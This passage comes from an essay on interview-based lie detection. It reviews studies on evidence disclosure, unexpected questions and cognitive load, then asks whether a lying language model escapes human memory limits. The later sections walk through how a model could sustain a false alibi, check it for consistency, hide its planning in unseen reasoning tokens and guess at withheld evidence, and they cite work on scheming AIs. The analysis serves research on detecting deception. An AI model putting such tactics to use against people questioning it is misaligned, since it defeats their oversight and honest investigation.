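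Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies*, tested timing again with 101 people who played guilty theft suspects in video calls, varying when the interviewer disclosed the evidence and how strong it was. Late disclosure led suspects to contradict the evidence and their own earlier statements more often. It didn't harm rapport or lead suspects to reveal more new information.

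The experiment was less informative about evidence strength, because participants didn't consistently see the supposedly strong evidence as stronger. It also had no innocent suspects, so although it can show that late disclosure makes guilty people contradict themselves more, it can't show how often innocent people would.

Stepwise disclosure of evidence may work partly by making innocent people look more honest. *Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence* (2013), the first test of the Evidence Framing Matrix, compared early, late and stepwise disclosure. Stepwise disclosure separated liars from truth-tellers well, but mainly because the truth-tellers' statements fitted the evidence unusually closely. Liars who heard the evidence in steps contradicted it little more than liars who heard it at the start.

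Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 156 adults in China, half as interviewers and half as mock suspects in a case about explosives in a backpack at a train station. One group of 26 interviewers had no training. A second group studied written and video instructions on the technique. A third group studied the same instructions and then questioned two simulated suspects, Simon and Charlie, who ran on an older OpenAI language model. An experimenter gave feedback after each practice interview. Every interviewer then questioned one human suspect for up to ten minutes.

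| Training | Lies identified | Truths identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 46.2% |
| Instructions | 10 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 61.5% |
| Instructions and simulated suspects | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 88.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from believing honest people. The untrained interviewers suspected almost everyone, so they caught most of the liars but disbelieved 10 of the 13 truth-tellers.

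The reason for the improvement is less clear. Liars contradicted the evidence about 4.5 times on average in both trained groups, compared with 1.5 times in the untrained group, so the simulated interviews didn't draw out more contradictions than the instructions alone. Li and colleagues also couldn't trace the better accuracy to greater use of the matrix. Perhaps practice taught interviewers what an evasive liar sounds like, which helped them recognise suspects who didn't sound that way. Thirteen honest suspects are too few to establish the reason, and the advantage over instructions alone narrowly missed statistical significance.

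Simon and Charlie are also poor evidence of how language models lie. Li and colleagues gave both rules for behaving like a typical guilty human, which meant leaving out or denying incriminating facts until the interviewer presented strong evidence. A model that invented its own strategy might behave differently.

Police cases are also more complicated than a staged theft. In *Proximity-Based Evidence Disclosure*, Oleszkiewicz, Madfors and colleagues argue that laboratory methods need adapting before investigators use them. They combined research with practical experience of homicide and robbery investigations.

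### Questions the liar did not prepare for

An interviewer without evidence can still look for gaps in what the liar knows. The best-known demonstration is a 2009 paper, *Outsmarting the Liars: The Benefit of Asking Unanticipated Questions*. Vrij, Leal and colleagues interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some of the pairs were lying. An interviewer questioned each person alone, starting with questions that liars would expect, such as what the pair did there. The interviewer then asked about the layout of the room and the order of events, and finally asked for a drawing of the restaurant.

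The liars' answers matched each other less well than the truth-tellers' did, but only on the questions they hadn't anticipated. Comparing two people's answers to those questions correctly classified up to 80% of participants, with drawings working best. The 80% figure was the best result from several measures, and a new sample might well give a lower one.

Two people who ate together at a restaurant can both draw the room from memory. Two liars have only the story they agreed on, so when an interviewer separates them and asks each for a drawing, neither can know where the other is putting the door. A better memory wouldn't solve this, but better preparation might, since two friends who had eaten at the restaurant a month earlier could agree to describe that lunch.

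With a single suspect, the interviewer can compare two versions of the same account. An earlier experiment had found that liars' drawings matched their verbal accounts less well than truth-tellers' did. *Drawing on Liars' Lack of Cognitive Flexibility* (2012) tested whether the mismatch came from drawing itself or from switching between words and pictures, and found that the switch was the important factor. A truth-teller can describe a room or sketch it from the same memory, but a liar who has prepared a description has to convert it into a picture.

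Liars also lose more detail than truth-tellers when asked about the same matter from a new perspective. In *Sorting the liars from the truth tellers*, 40 truth-tellers did five tasks in a room, while 40 liars watched the room through a window and made up a story about having done five tasks there. The interviewer asked questions in pairs, the first following the usual way of recalling events and the second shifting the perspective in time or space. Both groups gave less detail in answer to the second question, but the drop was larger for liars. Everyone also sorted objects while talking, which added cognitive load.

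Unanticipated questions don't always expose liars. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, liars planned to install a virus on a networked computer, and truth-tellers planned to install presentation software. Before either group could act, a confederate stopped them and asked about their intentions and how they had planned the task. The unanticipated questions drew longer answers than the anticipated ones, but liars' and truth-tellers' answers didn't differ in detail or plausibility.

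The interviewer has to guess what the suspect has prepared for. *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions* (2012) treats basic facts about a trip as the expected topic, and how someone planned the trip, how they would travel and what would happen at its main event as unexpected topics. A careful liar could prepare for all of these, especially after reading about the method.

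If the interviewer finds a gap, the suspect can either say "I don't know" and look evasive or make up an answer and have another invention to defend. In *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung*, Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010) used unanticipated questions to create such a dilemma for children aged 10 to 12.

### Asking again a week later

Researchers who interview people several times have often found liars to be about as consistent as truth-tellers, although many people think a story that changes between tellings is probably a lie. One explanation is that liars rehearse a story and repeat it as closely as they can, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time and make small mistakes.

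Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, used interviews that their group had designed to make repetition difficult. In the original experiment, 24 innocent people performed four tasks with an experimenter, while 24 guilty people committed a mock crime instead. The guilty participants could ask the experimenter for any details about the tasks that might help their alibi, but they mostly asked about the main events.

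An interviewer then asked everyone 16 questions about the tasks. Half concerned central facts, such as what the first task was, and half concerned minor details, such as how many chairs were in the office. The interviewer held a stopwatch throughout and told suspects that slow answers could be a sign of lying. A week later, without warning, the suspects had to answer the same questions again.

Masip and colleagues gave transcripts of both interviews to 475 students and 142 Spanish police officers. Different groups followed different instructions for judging who was lying.

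| What the readers used | Students | Police officers |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers across all 16 questions | 64.5% | 59.7% |
| Matching answers to central questions only | 73.7% | 71.5% |
| Their own judgement | 75.9% | 76.9% |
| Evasive answers | 87.0% | 85.5% |
| Matching and evasive answers combined | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| A list of the correct answers | 98.8% | 98.9% |

Answers counted as evasive if they gave no information, such as "I don't remember". Evasiveness identified liars much better than inconsistency did, which supports the view that missing knowledge gives liars away. Someone who was never in the office has no memory of its chairs. Even readers who received no instructions were right about three times in four, apparently because many noticed inconsistent and evasive answers.

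The original interviewers were only 54% accurate. They had questioned each suspect in just one of the two interviews, so they could not compare answers across both, as the readers could.

The readers' results probably overstate how well the method would work on new suspects. They judged someone to be lying if the number of evasive or inconsistent answers passed a cutoff, and the researchers had calculated the cutoffs from the same 48 people's interviews. The innocent suspects had also just finished the tasks when they first answered the questions. A person with a genuine alibi from three months ago may not remember details such as the number of chairs.

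Masip's group also wrongly predicted that liars' answers would be least consistent on minor details, because liars had asked mostly about central facts while preparing. The gap in consistency between liars and truth-tellers was larger on the central questions. The gap in evasive answers was larger on the minor questions, as the group had predicted.

### Getting people to say more

An interviewer may encourage a suspect to say more by asking for a second account or by playing a model statement, which is a recording of someone describing an unrelated event in great detail. The recording shows the suspect how much detail is expected. Truth-tellers can usually add more than liars because they have real memories to search.

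Counting details during a conversation is impractical, and no set number of them shows that an account is honest. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, therefore pooled 14 articles on features that are easier to notice in conversation. Complications are events that make a story less simple, such as missing a friend at first because he was waiting at another entrance. Truth-tellers mentioned more of these than liars did, with an effect size d between 0.51 and 0.62. The difference in total details was smaller, with d between 0.28 and 0.45.

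Liars relied more on common knowledge, for example by saying they spent a couple of hours at the National Museum, which anyone could say without having been there. They also made more excuses for not providing information, for example that a bungee jump was over too quickly to describe.

Complications are a stronger cue than most, but if the counts follow a bell curve, an effect size (d) of about 0.6 would still give only about 62% accuracy in telling liars from truth tellers. Interviewing techniques such as the model statement didn't affect the results. Vrij's group did most of the research on these cues and encourages other researchers to test them.

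Interviewers can also use evidence to get more information from guilty suspects. The University of Gothenburg's *Strategic presentation of evidence makes criminal suspects reveal more information* describes the Shift-of-Strategy approach, in which the interviewer presents evidence so that holding back looks like a poor way to seem innocent. Guilty suspects tended to change strategy and share more. The approach is meant to uncover information about the crime rather than to judge whether the suspect is lying, but like strategic use of evidence, it relies on the suspect's beliefs about what the interviewer already knows.

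### Where memory still matters

The information-based methods also make interviews more demanding. In the police-trainee experiment, liars reported more mental effort than truth-tellers when their interviewer had been trained in the technique, but not when the interviewer was untrained. Hartwig concludes that the technique puts more pressure on the guilty than on the innocent, which is also the aim of load-based interviewing. A thief has to remember what he has denied while guessing what the interviewer will reveal next.

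That extra effort may not be why he contradicts the evidence. When he says that he never touched the briefcase, he remembers touching it but has guessed wrongly about what the police know. Memory matters more for within-statement inconsistencies, because a liar may lose track of his earlier answers. But he may also remember them and change his story because the fingerprints leave him no better option.

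Unexpected questions burden memory more directly, because the liar has to keep each invented answer consistent with the rest of his story and remember it in case he is asked again. The stopwatch in the repeated interviews made this even harder. Masip and colleagues describe it as a way of adding cognitive load. Since every suspect faced it, the experiment can't show how well the questions would have worked without it.

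The week between those interviews tested long-term memory rather than working memory. A liar who could consult an exact transcript of the first interview could repeat every invented answer in the second, and the interviewer would find no inconsistencies. But he still wouldn't know how many chairs were really in the office, so an interviewer with a photograph of the room could catch him lying.

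## How much accuracy the methods add

Some experiments on information-based methods have reported accuracies of 80% or 85%, but most of them had a few dozen suspects each. To estimate the accuracy an interviewer can usually expect, researchers average the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis, normally giving larger studies more weight. The estimate depends a good deal on which results they include.

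### The 2017 meta-analysis

The main figures in this debate come from *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017), which pooled studies of three techniques: imposing cognitive load, encouraging people to say more, and asking unexpected questions. Fourteen of the studies directly compared the cognitive approach with a standard interview.

| | Standard interview | Cognitive approach | Gain |
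|---|---|---|---|
| Truths identified | 57% | 67% | 10 points |
| Lies identified | 47% | 67% | 20 points |
| Total accuracy | 56% | 71% | 15 points |

Suppose interviewers question 100 honest people and 100 liars. On these figures, they would falsely accuse 43 honest people and miss 53 liars using standard interviews. With the cognitive approach, both numbers would fall to 33, so greater suspicion alone can't explain the gain.

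The totals don't quite match the rows above them. If every study had reported all three figures, 67% accuracy on truths and 67% on lies would give a total close to 67%, but the table gives 71%. Presumably some studies reported only a total. The gain is about 15 points whether we use the totals or the separate figures for truths and lies, which average 52% for standard interviews.

Load-based methods did worse than the cognitive approach as a whole. Vrij and Leal report that in the meta-analysis, imposing load gave 58% accuracy on truth-tellers and 63% on liars. The other two techniques presumably raised the average. Imposing load barely improved accuracy on truth-tellers, which was 57% in standard interviews.

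### The dispute over the figures

In *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) reanalysed the same data and concluded that Vrij's group had overstated the evidence.

Part of the dispute is about whose accuracy the 71% describes. In some studies, people watch an interview and decide whether the speaker is lying, while in others a statistical formula decides. If people judge 58% of a set of interviews correctly and a formula judges 80% correctly, the average is 69%, which describes neither. A police force that expected its trained detectives to reach 69% would be overestimating their accuracy.

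In *Detecting Deception through Linguistic Cues*, untrained judges were 54.7% accurate and experts 59.4%, while machine-learning algorithms reached 69.4% with features that psychologists had proposed as signs of lying and 77.3% with features that software extracted from the text. Brennen and Magnussen write that researchers studying Criterion-Based Content Analysis, a checklist for judging whether a statement comes from real experience, had treated the best statistical result as if people could match it. This raised the method's apparent accuracy from about 58% to about 70%.

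Levine and colleagues therefore analysed human judgements and statistical classification separately. Vrij's group replied in *A re-analysis that supports our main results* (2017), which appeared online before the critique was printed. They said they had averaged the two kinds of result on statistical grounds, and that doing so was not a confound.

The comparison would be confounded if, for example, formulas had judged the cognitive interviews and people had judged the standard ones. If each study treated both kinds of interview alike, the 15-point gain could still reflect a fair comparison, but the 71% would still be a poor guide to how well a detective would do.

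Levine and colleagues also found unusually low accuracy in the studies' control conditions, which used standard interviews. Suppose observers normally judge 54% of standard interviews correctly, but in one study they judge only 45% correctly, perhaps because several honest speakers happened to look shifty. If observers judge 60% of the cognitive interviews correctly, the study will report a gain of 15 points, although 60% is only six points above the usual accuracy for standard interviews.

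Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, gives an example from another area of lie detection. In 2014, ten Brinke and colleagues compared people's direct verdicts with indirect measures, which aim to detect impressions people don't know they have. In their first experiment, the direct verdicts were worse than chance (d = −0.23) and the indirect measures were better than chance (d = 0.32). But direct verdicts normally score about 0.40, which is higher than the indirect measures scored. Levine regards unusually poor control results, like these direct verdicts, as an early warning that a finding won't replicate, because odd results tend not to recur.

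It is harder to say whether the control results in the 2017 meta-analysis were odd. Their total accuracy of 56% is slightly above the 54% that Bond and DePaulo found for human judges, but it presumably includes some classifications made by formulas. Hartwig and Bond estimated that formulas would classify about 68% of new statements correctly, so a mixture of people and formulas should score somewhere between 54% and 68%, and 56% looks low for that range. Vrij's group replied that the charge depends entirely on the benchmark and the statistical method, and they seem to be right that the benchmark matters.

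Levine and colleagues' remaining objection was that the most supportive findings came from the least reliable data. An average raised by such findings is probably too high. Small samples are one reason a result may be unreliable. If an interviewer with a true accuracy of 60% judges only 20 people, luck can easily produce a score of 50% or 70%. With 200 people, the score will usually fall between about 53% and 67%.

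Vrij's group replied that Levine's data did not show a reliable relationship between weak data and high accuracy in the cognitive interviews (p = .16). If there were no such relationship, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about 16% of the time, so the result doesn't establish the relationship or rule it out.

The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. Levine and colleagues still found an advantage, though much smaller than originally claimed, and Vrij's group said both teams had found a modest improvement.

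### How well people do

Police forces mostly need to know how often a person will correctly judge whether someone is lying. Mac Giolla and Luke (2020) examined human observers specifically in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy*. Their meta-analysis covered 23 studies with nearly 3,000 participants, according to ZME Science's *How to spot a liar*.

| | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
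|---|---|---|
| All observers | 60.0% | 56.4% to 63.5% |
| All observers, corrected for bias | 55.0% | 48.8% to 61.2% |
| Observers who did not know which cues to look for | 52.4% | 48.8% to 55.9% |
| Observers who knew which cues to look for | 75.8% | 71.5% to 79.9% |

The overall figure of 60% is 11 points below the total in the 2017 meta-analysis. Correcting for journals' preference for positive results gives 55%, one point above the 54% that Bond and DePaulo found for people with no special method. The confidence interval for the corrected figure includes 50%, so the result is compatible with guessing, but also with a gain of about seven points over Bond and DePaulo's figure. For imposed load, Vrij and Leal cite a total accuracy of 58.39% from the same meta-analysis.

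The last two rows of the table suggest that the questions alone do little for an observer who doesn't know what to look for. For example, if a suspect tells the same short story twice and adds nothing the second time, such an observer may be impressed by the consistency, while one who knows that truth-tellers usually remember more on a second telling may become suspicious.

Still, the 76% doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from the questions, because knowing the cues may help just as much with an ordinary interview. Verschuere's interviewers, for instance, reached 79% by judging detail alone. To separate the two effects, a researcher could have informed and uninformed observers judge both cognitive and standard interviews. If informed observers did equally well with each, interviewers could learn the cues and skip the special questions.

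Brennen and Magnussen raise a different problem, which affects many experiments where observers judge a series of statements. An observer who has learned that false accounts tend to be shorter can, after hearing several, tell what counts as short in that experiment and adjust their verdicts. A detective with one suspect and a four-minute account has no other accounts to compare it with. Brennen and Magnussen suggest reanalysing the existing experiments using only each observer's first verdict, which might produce lower accuracy figures.

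They also describe an experiment in which experienced American police officers spent eight hours learning to interpret the details of a statement. The officers' accuracy rose from barely above chance to around 90%. The training was part of a method called Assessment Criteria Indicative of Deception, which uses techniques such as asking people to recall an event in different orders. Much of the evidence for the method comes from a single laboratory, and a well-read suspect could learn the criteria too.

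Mac Giolla and Luke are optimistic about future research, but they qualify the 76% figure. They found signs of publication bias and considerable differences between studies, and they note that there is little research on suspects who try to beat the method. The confidence interval of 71.5% to 79.9% describes the average across studies, so a particular group of detectives could easily score outside it. The pooled evidence suggests that untrained observers gain little or nothing from these techniques. Trained observers may gain a lot in the laboratory, though their true accuracy is probably below 76%.

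### A thousand interviews

Most of these percentages come from experiments with about equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data, considering what that even split implies. Liars can be much rarer outside the laboratory. Suppose border officers interview 1,000 travellers about the purpose of their trip, of whom 50 (5%) are lying. The table shows the results if the officers were equally accurate with liars and truth-tellers.

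| Accuracy | Liars caught | Liars missed | Honest people accused | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 380 | 7% |
| 70% | 35 | 15 | 285 | 11% |
| 76% | 38 | 12 | 228 | 14% |

Raising the officers' accuracy from 60% to 70% catches five more liars and spares 95 honest travellers from accusation, but almost nine in ten of the people they accuse are still honest. Even if the officers matched the best average in Mac Giolla and Luke's analysis, about six in seven accusations would be false. The officers would need to be 95% accurate for half of their accusations to be correct.

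Total accuracy is a misleading measure when lies are this rare. An officer who believed all 1,000 travellers would be 95% accurate and catch no liars. The total accuracy of Bond and DePaulo's typical judges would rise from 54% to about 60% at the border, only because more of the people they judged would be honest.

The officers could also change how much suspicion they need before accusing someone. Brennen and Magnussen cite a calculation for Criterion-Based Content Analysis that assumes the checklist works about as well as its supporters could hope. A cutoff low enough to catch 95% of lies would also misclassify 75% of true statements, so the officers would accuse more than 700 honest travellers. A cutoff strict enough to misclassify only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies. The officers would then accuse nine or ten honest travellers and catch fewer than five of the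 50 liars.

A method with 70% accuracy could still help officers decide whom to check. Of 1,000 travellers, 50 of them lying, it would flag 320, including 35 of the liars. Among the 680 it cleared, 15 would be lying, or about 2%, compared with 5% of all travellers. If the check is a phone call to a hotel, checking 320 people instead of 1,000 saves a lot of work, and a false alarm delays an honest traveller by a few minutes. Detaining 285 honest people to catch 35 liars would be much harder to justify.

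The method would look better in an investigation where half the suspects were lying. Of 1,000 suspects, the interviewers would correctly accuse 350 and wrongly accuse 150, so 70% of their accusations would be correct. But detectives rarely know what share of suspects are lying.

### Which techniques come out ahead

In *Which lie detection tools are ready for use*, Vrij and Fisher compared eight tools on ten criteria, five of them based on American legal guidelines. They judged two of the cognitive tools ready for real interviews: strategic use of evidence and encouraging people to say more. They would also accept unexpected questions and the verifiability approach if research continued to support them. The verifiability approach looks at how many details in an account an investigator could check. They advised against imposing cognitive load. Later evidence supports much the same order but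 calls for more caution about how much any of the techniques adds.

The case for strategic use of evidence is the strongest, if the interviewer has some evidence. Its main features are a free account from the interviewee, followed by late and gradual disclosure of the evidence. Brennen and Magnussen call these features the best current general advice for practitioners, and the meta-analysis on the timing of disclosure supports that advice.

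Its accuracy figures are not directly comparable with those for the other techniques, however, because an interviewer who holds a fingerprint report starts with an advantage. A colleague or a court can examine a contradiction later, whereas an impression that the suspect was thinking hard is difficult to check.

When there is no evidence to withhold, encouraging people to say more is probably the best choice. Brennen and Magnussen think it shows the most promise of the three techniques in the 2017 meta-analysis. Researchers have tried many versions, such as asking people to sketch an event or place it on a timeline. According to *The Segmented Interview*, such techniques have generally improved both recall and the cues that separate truths from lies. How much they improve a human judge's accuracy is less clear, and the model statement made no difference to the cues that Vrij, Palena and colleagues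 pooled. Even if the interviewer can't tell who is lying, a witness who says more gives the police more to investigate.

The verifiability approach also gives police details they can check, such as a card payment at a named petrol station. The meta-analysis *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) pooled 28 comparisons and found that truth-tellers gave more verifiable details (d = 0.49). If the counts follow a bell curve, that difference alone would give about 60% accuracy. The meta-analysis found no evidence that liars compensate by giving more details that can't be checked. Brennen and Magnussen warn that most of the studies were too small, and that the approach's originators co-wrote many of those with the largest effects.

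Unexpected questions are harder to rank because their results vary. They worked well on pairs of people who said they had had lunch together, but not on people questioned about their plans for a computer. What the interviewer looks for in the answers also matters. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* describes the technique as a way of making liars' answers less detailed, plausible or consistent. *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies* instead combines errors with response times in interviews about identity. A traveller with a false passport may have memorised the date of birth but need a moment to work out the matching star sign. Police already record many interviews, so an analyst could time the pauses afterwards without the suspect knowing they mattered.

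Imposed load comes last because of its low pooled accuracy and the failed replication by Brimbal and colleagues.

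## The view that a machine liar escapes these limits

Imposing cognitive load adds little accuracy even with human suspects, and the theory behind it looks weaker still for language models. A person lying under load may run out of mental capacity, but a model is less tightly limited because it can write more reasoning tokens before replying to a harder question. OpenAI's product page for *GPT-6 Astra*, a leading model, gives a limit of 128,000 tokens per answer, about the length of a novel. Throughout the questioning, a model can also reread everything it has said and check a cover story before using it, and the questioner may not see it hesitate. If that is right, load-based methods depend on the liar being human.

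### How much a model can keep in view

The leading models' context windows now hold about a million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that figure for Anthropic's strongest public model and equates it to about 1,500 A4 pages. GPT-6 Astra's window holds 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the same figures for the version OpenAI released in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* gives a million tokens for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Real Python's *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained* reports the same for a sibling model that thinks longer. Chat subscriptions can have smaller windows. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists sizes from 200,000 to a million tokens, depending on the model.

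People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour of questions and answers comes to about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. A million-token context window could hold more than 80 hours of conversation. The model's private drafting takes up some of that space, since Anthropic counts Claude's thinking for a turn towards the window, but an interviewer is unlikely to fill it by talking.

A long context window would be much less useful to a liar if models forgot its contents the way people forget a conversation. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. In the digit span task, people saw digits one at a time and typed them back, and the sequences grew longer until the person failed twice at the same length. People managed 6.88 digits on average, while every model managed 20.

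Some of the other tasks were closer to an interview. Participants repeated digits in reverse, answered questions about the order of events in a 600-word story, and kept track of where people lived as they moved from city to city. With ordinary instructions, the models came close to a perfect score on all ten tasks, regardless of their size or whether they wrote out their reasoning.

The human participants had to answer after the text disappeared, whereas a model can look back at any earlier token in its context window. This makes the comparison uneven as a test of memory, but similar to questioning two suspects when only one has a transcript. However, nobody in the study was lying, and the texts were short.

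Wang and colleagues then tried to make the models remember less. Telling them to act like a human participant had no effect on digit span in any of the nine models, and reminding them that people forget things helped in only a few cases. On the task about who lived where, both instructions made the scores of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, less like people's. Showing GPT-5.4 five real participants' results on the same task made it more humanlike, but showing it their results on a different working-memory task hardly helped.

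Taking the text away worked better. The researchers had each model condense what it read into a store with four entries, then answer from the store alone. They chose four because psychologists commonly estimate that human working memory holds about four chunks of information. The restriction raised the similarity between models' and people's scores on digit span by as much as 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions.

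Even then, the models made different mistakes from people. When people got a sequence of digits wrong, 55% of their answers had the right length. The figure was 87% for models given only the reminder about forgetting, often because they repeated the whole sequence with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Models with the four-entry store tended to cut the sequence short. A developer who wants a simulated suspect to struggle like a person has to design it to do so, and a model posing as a human suspect might arouse suspicion by remembering too well.

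### A false alibi of twelve events

Suppose an employee stole a laptop from his office on Thursday evening. He tells an interviewer that he spent the evening in town. He says he caught a bus, drew some cash, bought an umbrella, ate at a noodle bar, walked to a cinema, bought a ticket, bought popcorn, watched a film, rang his sister, bought milk, took a taxi home and fed the cat, all of which is false. The interviewer has a door log showing that the employee's pass opened the office at 8.10 p.m., but hasn't mentioned it.

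Suppose a language model tells the same story in a text chat. Its instructions describe the theft and tell it to play the thief. Everything it has told the interviewer stays in its context window, but the window contains nothing about the door log.

| Method | What the man needs | What the model needs | Can the model meet the need cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-order recall | To keep finding the previous event while he talks | The events and their order, which are in the transcript | Yes |
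| Secondary task | Enough spare capacity to do two things at once | Space in the window, and tokens to work on each task | Usually |
| Unexpected question | A quick, plausible invention that he can remember later | A plausible invention, which then joins the transcript | Yes for a consistent answer, no for a true one |
| Withheld evidence | To know or guess what the interviewer can prove | To know or guess what the interviewer can prove | No |

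The man can't hold twelve events in working memory, so he has to keep most of the story in long-term memory and fetch parts of it as he speaks. Suppose he can find an event only by running through the story from the start and stopping just before the one he last mentioned. To tell the story backwards, he would have to run through 12 + 11 + 10 and so on down to 1, or 78 events. Splitting the evening into three scenes of four events would cut this to 30, though he would also have to remember which scene he was in. An honest man might have to do some of this too, which would help explain why reversal separates liars from truth-tellers so poorly.

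The model can number the events in its reasoning tokens and then recount them in reverse, from 12 to 1. Even without written reasoning, its first account is still in its context window, so it only has to reverse the order and adjust the linking words.

If a secondary task involves memorising a pattern of four dots, a human liar has to keep rehearsing the pattern while he talks. A model could receive the pattern as four grid references, which would stay in its context window without rehearsal. It could finish the alibi before turning to the dots, and the interviewer would receive both answers together. Some other ways to add load hardly apply to models. A text-based model has no gaze to hold, and the leading models can answer in many languages. A secondary task might still cause trouble if it required more computation than one forward pass allows and the model could not write out its working.

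### Checking the story before answering

If the man adds that he stopped at a chemist's, he should check the new event against all twelve existing ones, in case he has put himself in two places at once. He probably checks only a few.

A model can write out the comparisons. If each takes 20 tokens, twelve take 240. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.2's output at 103 tokens per second, so the check would take a little over two seconds. Comparing all 66 pairs of the original twelve events would take 1,320 tokens, or about 13 seconds, and cost about five cents at the model's price of $40 per million output tokens. The model could still overlook a conflict, but it would have time to run the check while someone waited for an answer.

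Anyone with access to a model's reasoning tokens might read the cover story as the model develops it, unlike a human liar's mental rehearsal, which nobody else can read. The model's advantage over an interviewer therefore depends on the interviewer not seeing those tokens. If the software discards them after each answer, the model loses any part of the plan that it hasn't yet told the interviewer.

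An interviewer who sees only the replies will learn little from a pause. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 took about 232 seconds to begin its answer at its maximum effort setting. A human suspect who stayed silent for nearly four minutes would look suspicious, but the model can take that long to answer a hard question honestly. The software could also send every reply after the same interval. Response times would be useful if lies reliably took more reasoning than truths and the interviewer could measure the difference.

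Prolonged questioning is also unlikely to wear a model down. An ordinary chat model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change during a conversation, so its five-hundredth answer comes from the same network as its first, although it has more text to process. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that works on ambiguous problems for days and verifies its own work. Anthropic writes that an earlier version, Fable 5, stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its results by using its own notes. These are a developer's descriptions of its own products doing technical tasks, so they are only indirect evidence that a model could sustain a lie for that long.

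### A question about the ticket desk

The interviewer now asks the man where the ticket desk was as he came into the cinema. The man hasn't prepared for this, so he says it was on the left and has to remember that from now on. The model can make the same guess, but its answer stays in the transcript, so it can look up what it said if the interviewer returns to the question an hour later.

A model could also invent a fluent answer to every question and so avoid the evasive replies that gave away many liars in Masip and colleagues' repeated interviews. But an interviewer who knows the correct answers could still catch the model in an error, such as putting a desk on the wrong side of a room, just as they could catch a person.

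A model with web access could search for photographs of the foyer before answering. That would supply some of the missing knowledge, as a visit to the cinema would for the man. A search wouldn't reveal details nobody has published, such as whether a ticket machine was out of order on Thursday.

The model also depends on having the transcript. If the interviewer starts a new conversation a week later and the software carries nothing over, the model will have no record of what it said about the desk, while the man would probably remember at least some of his answers. A saved copy of the first interview would remove this weakness, so an interviewer needs to know what the software stores before treating a changed answer as informative.

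Two copies of a model questioned in separate chats, unable to communicate, would have the same difficulty matching each other's answers as the lying pairs whom Vrij and colleagues asked to draw a restaurant. But the copies might agree more often than two people would, because identical networks tend to produce the same likely answers. Both could put the ticket desk on the left without having arranged it, and the interviewer might mistake that agreement for a shared memory.

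### The evidence the model has not seen

Finally, the interviewer asks whether he went back to the office that evening. The man remembers that he did, but he doesn't know whether anyone can prove it. The model is in the same position. Its instructions describe the theft and its context window contains the whole false alibi, so it can check that it put the thief in the cinema at 8.10 p.m. But nothing in that text shows that the interviewer has a log placing him at the office door.

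Perfect recall of one's own story therefore helps a great deal when the interviewer asks for it in reverse order, but very little when the interviewer is withholding evidence. A long alibi may even increase the risk of being caught, however consistent it is. If the interviewer has an independent 10% chance of holding evidence against each of the twelve events, the chance that at least one event conflicts with the evidence is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. With only four events, it would be about 34%. Saying less reduces this risk for both the man and the model, but remembering the story better does not.

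The model may be able to guess more carefully than the man. It could list the records that offices and town centres usually keep, such as door logs, security footage and card payments, and look for a story consistent with most of them. It might decide to admit that the thief went back at ten past eight and say that he had left his keys there. That would fit the door log, but if the interviewer had no log, the model would have placed the thief at the scene unnecessarily. More reasoning can improve the guess, but the model still wouldn't know whether the interviewer had the log.

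If the model denies going back and the interviewer then reveals the log, the model can use the transcript to choose a new explanation that contradicts as few of its earlier answers as possible. But it can't withdraw the denial, and the interviewer can check the transcript too.

All this assumes that the machine cannot access the evidence. A company that questions an AI agent about its actions on company computers may keep the logs on a system the agent can search, and withholding them achieves nothing if the agent has already read them.

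### Having the text and using it

A model may have the right text in its context window and still use it wrongly, which is the main objection to the view that machines escape human limits. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, found that similar items in a list misled 15 fairly small models even though the whole list stayed in the window. The false alibi also contains similar items, since the thief claims to have bought an umbrella, a ticket, popcorn and milk. If the interviewer asks what he bought just before the popcorn, a model could wrongly answer "an umbrella" even though the correct order is in its window.

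## The view that machines have limits of their own

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith argues that a model has more to do when it lies than when it tells the truth, even if it can reread everything it has said. Vrij similarly points out that a human liar has to invent a story and keep it straight. An honest speaker can draw on real events, which are already detailed and consistent.

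A bigger memory doesn't remove that extra work, and two other limits could make it harder. A model may misread a transcript even though it has every word, and it can do only so much consecutive thinking before it has to write something down.

### The cost of deceiving

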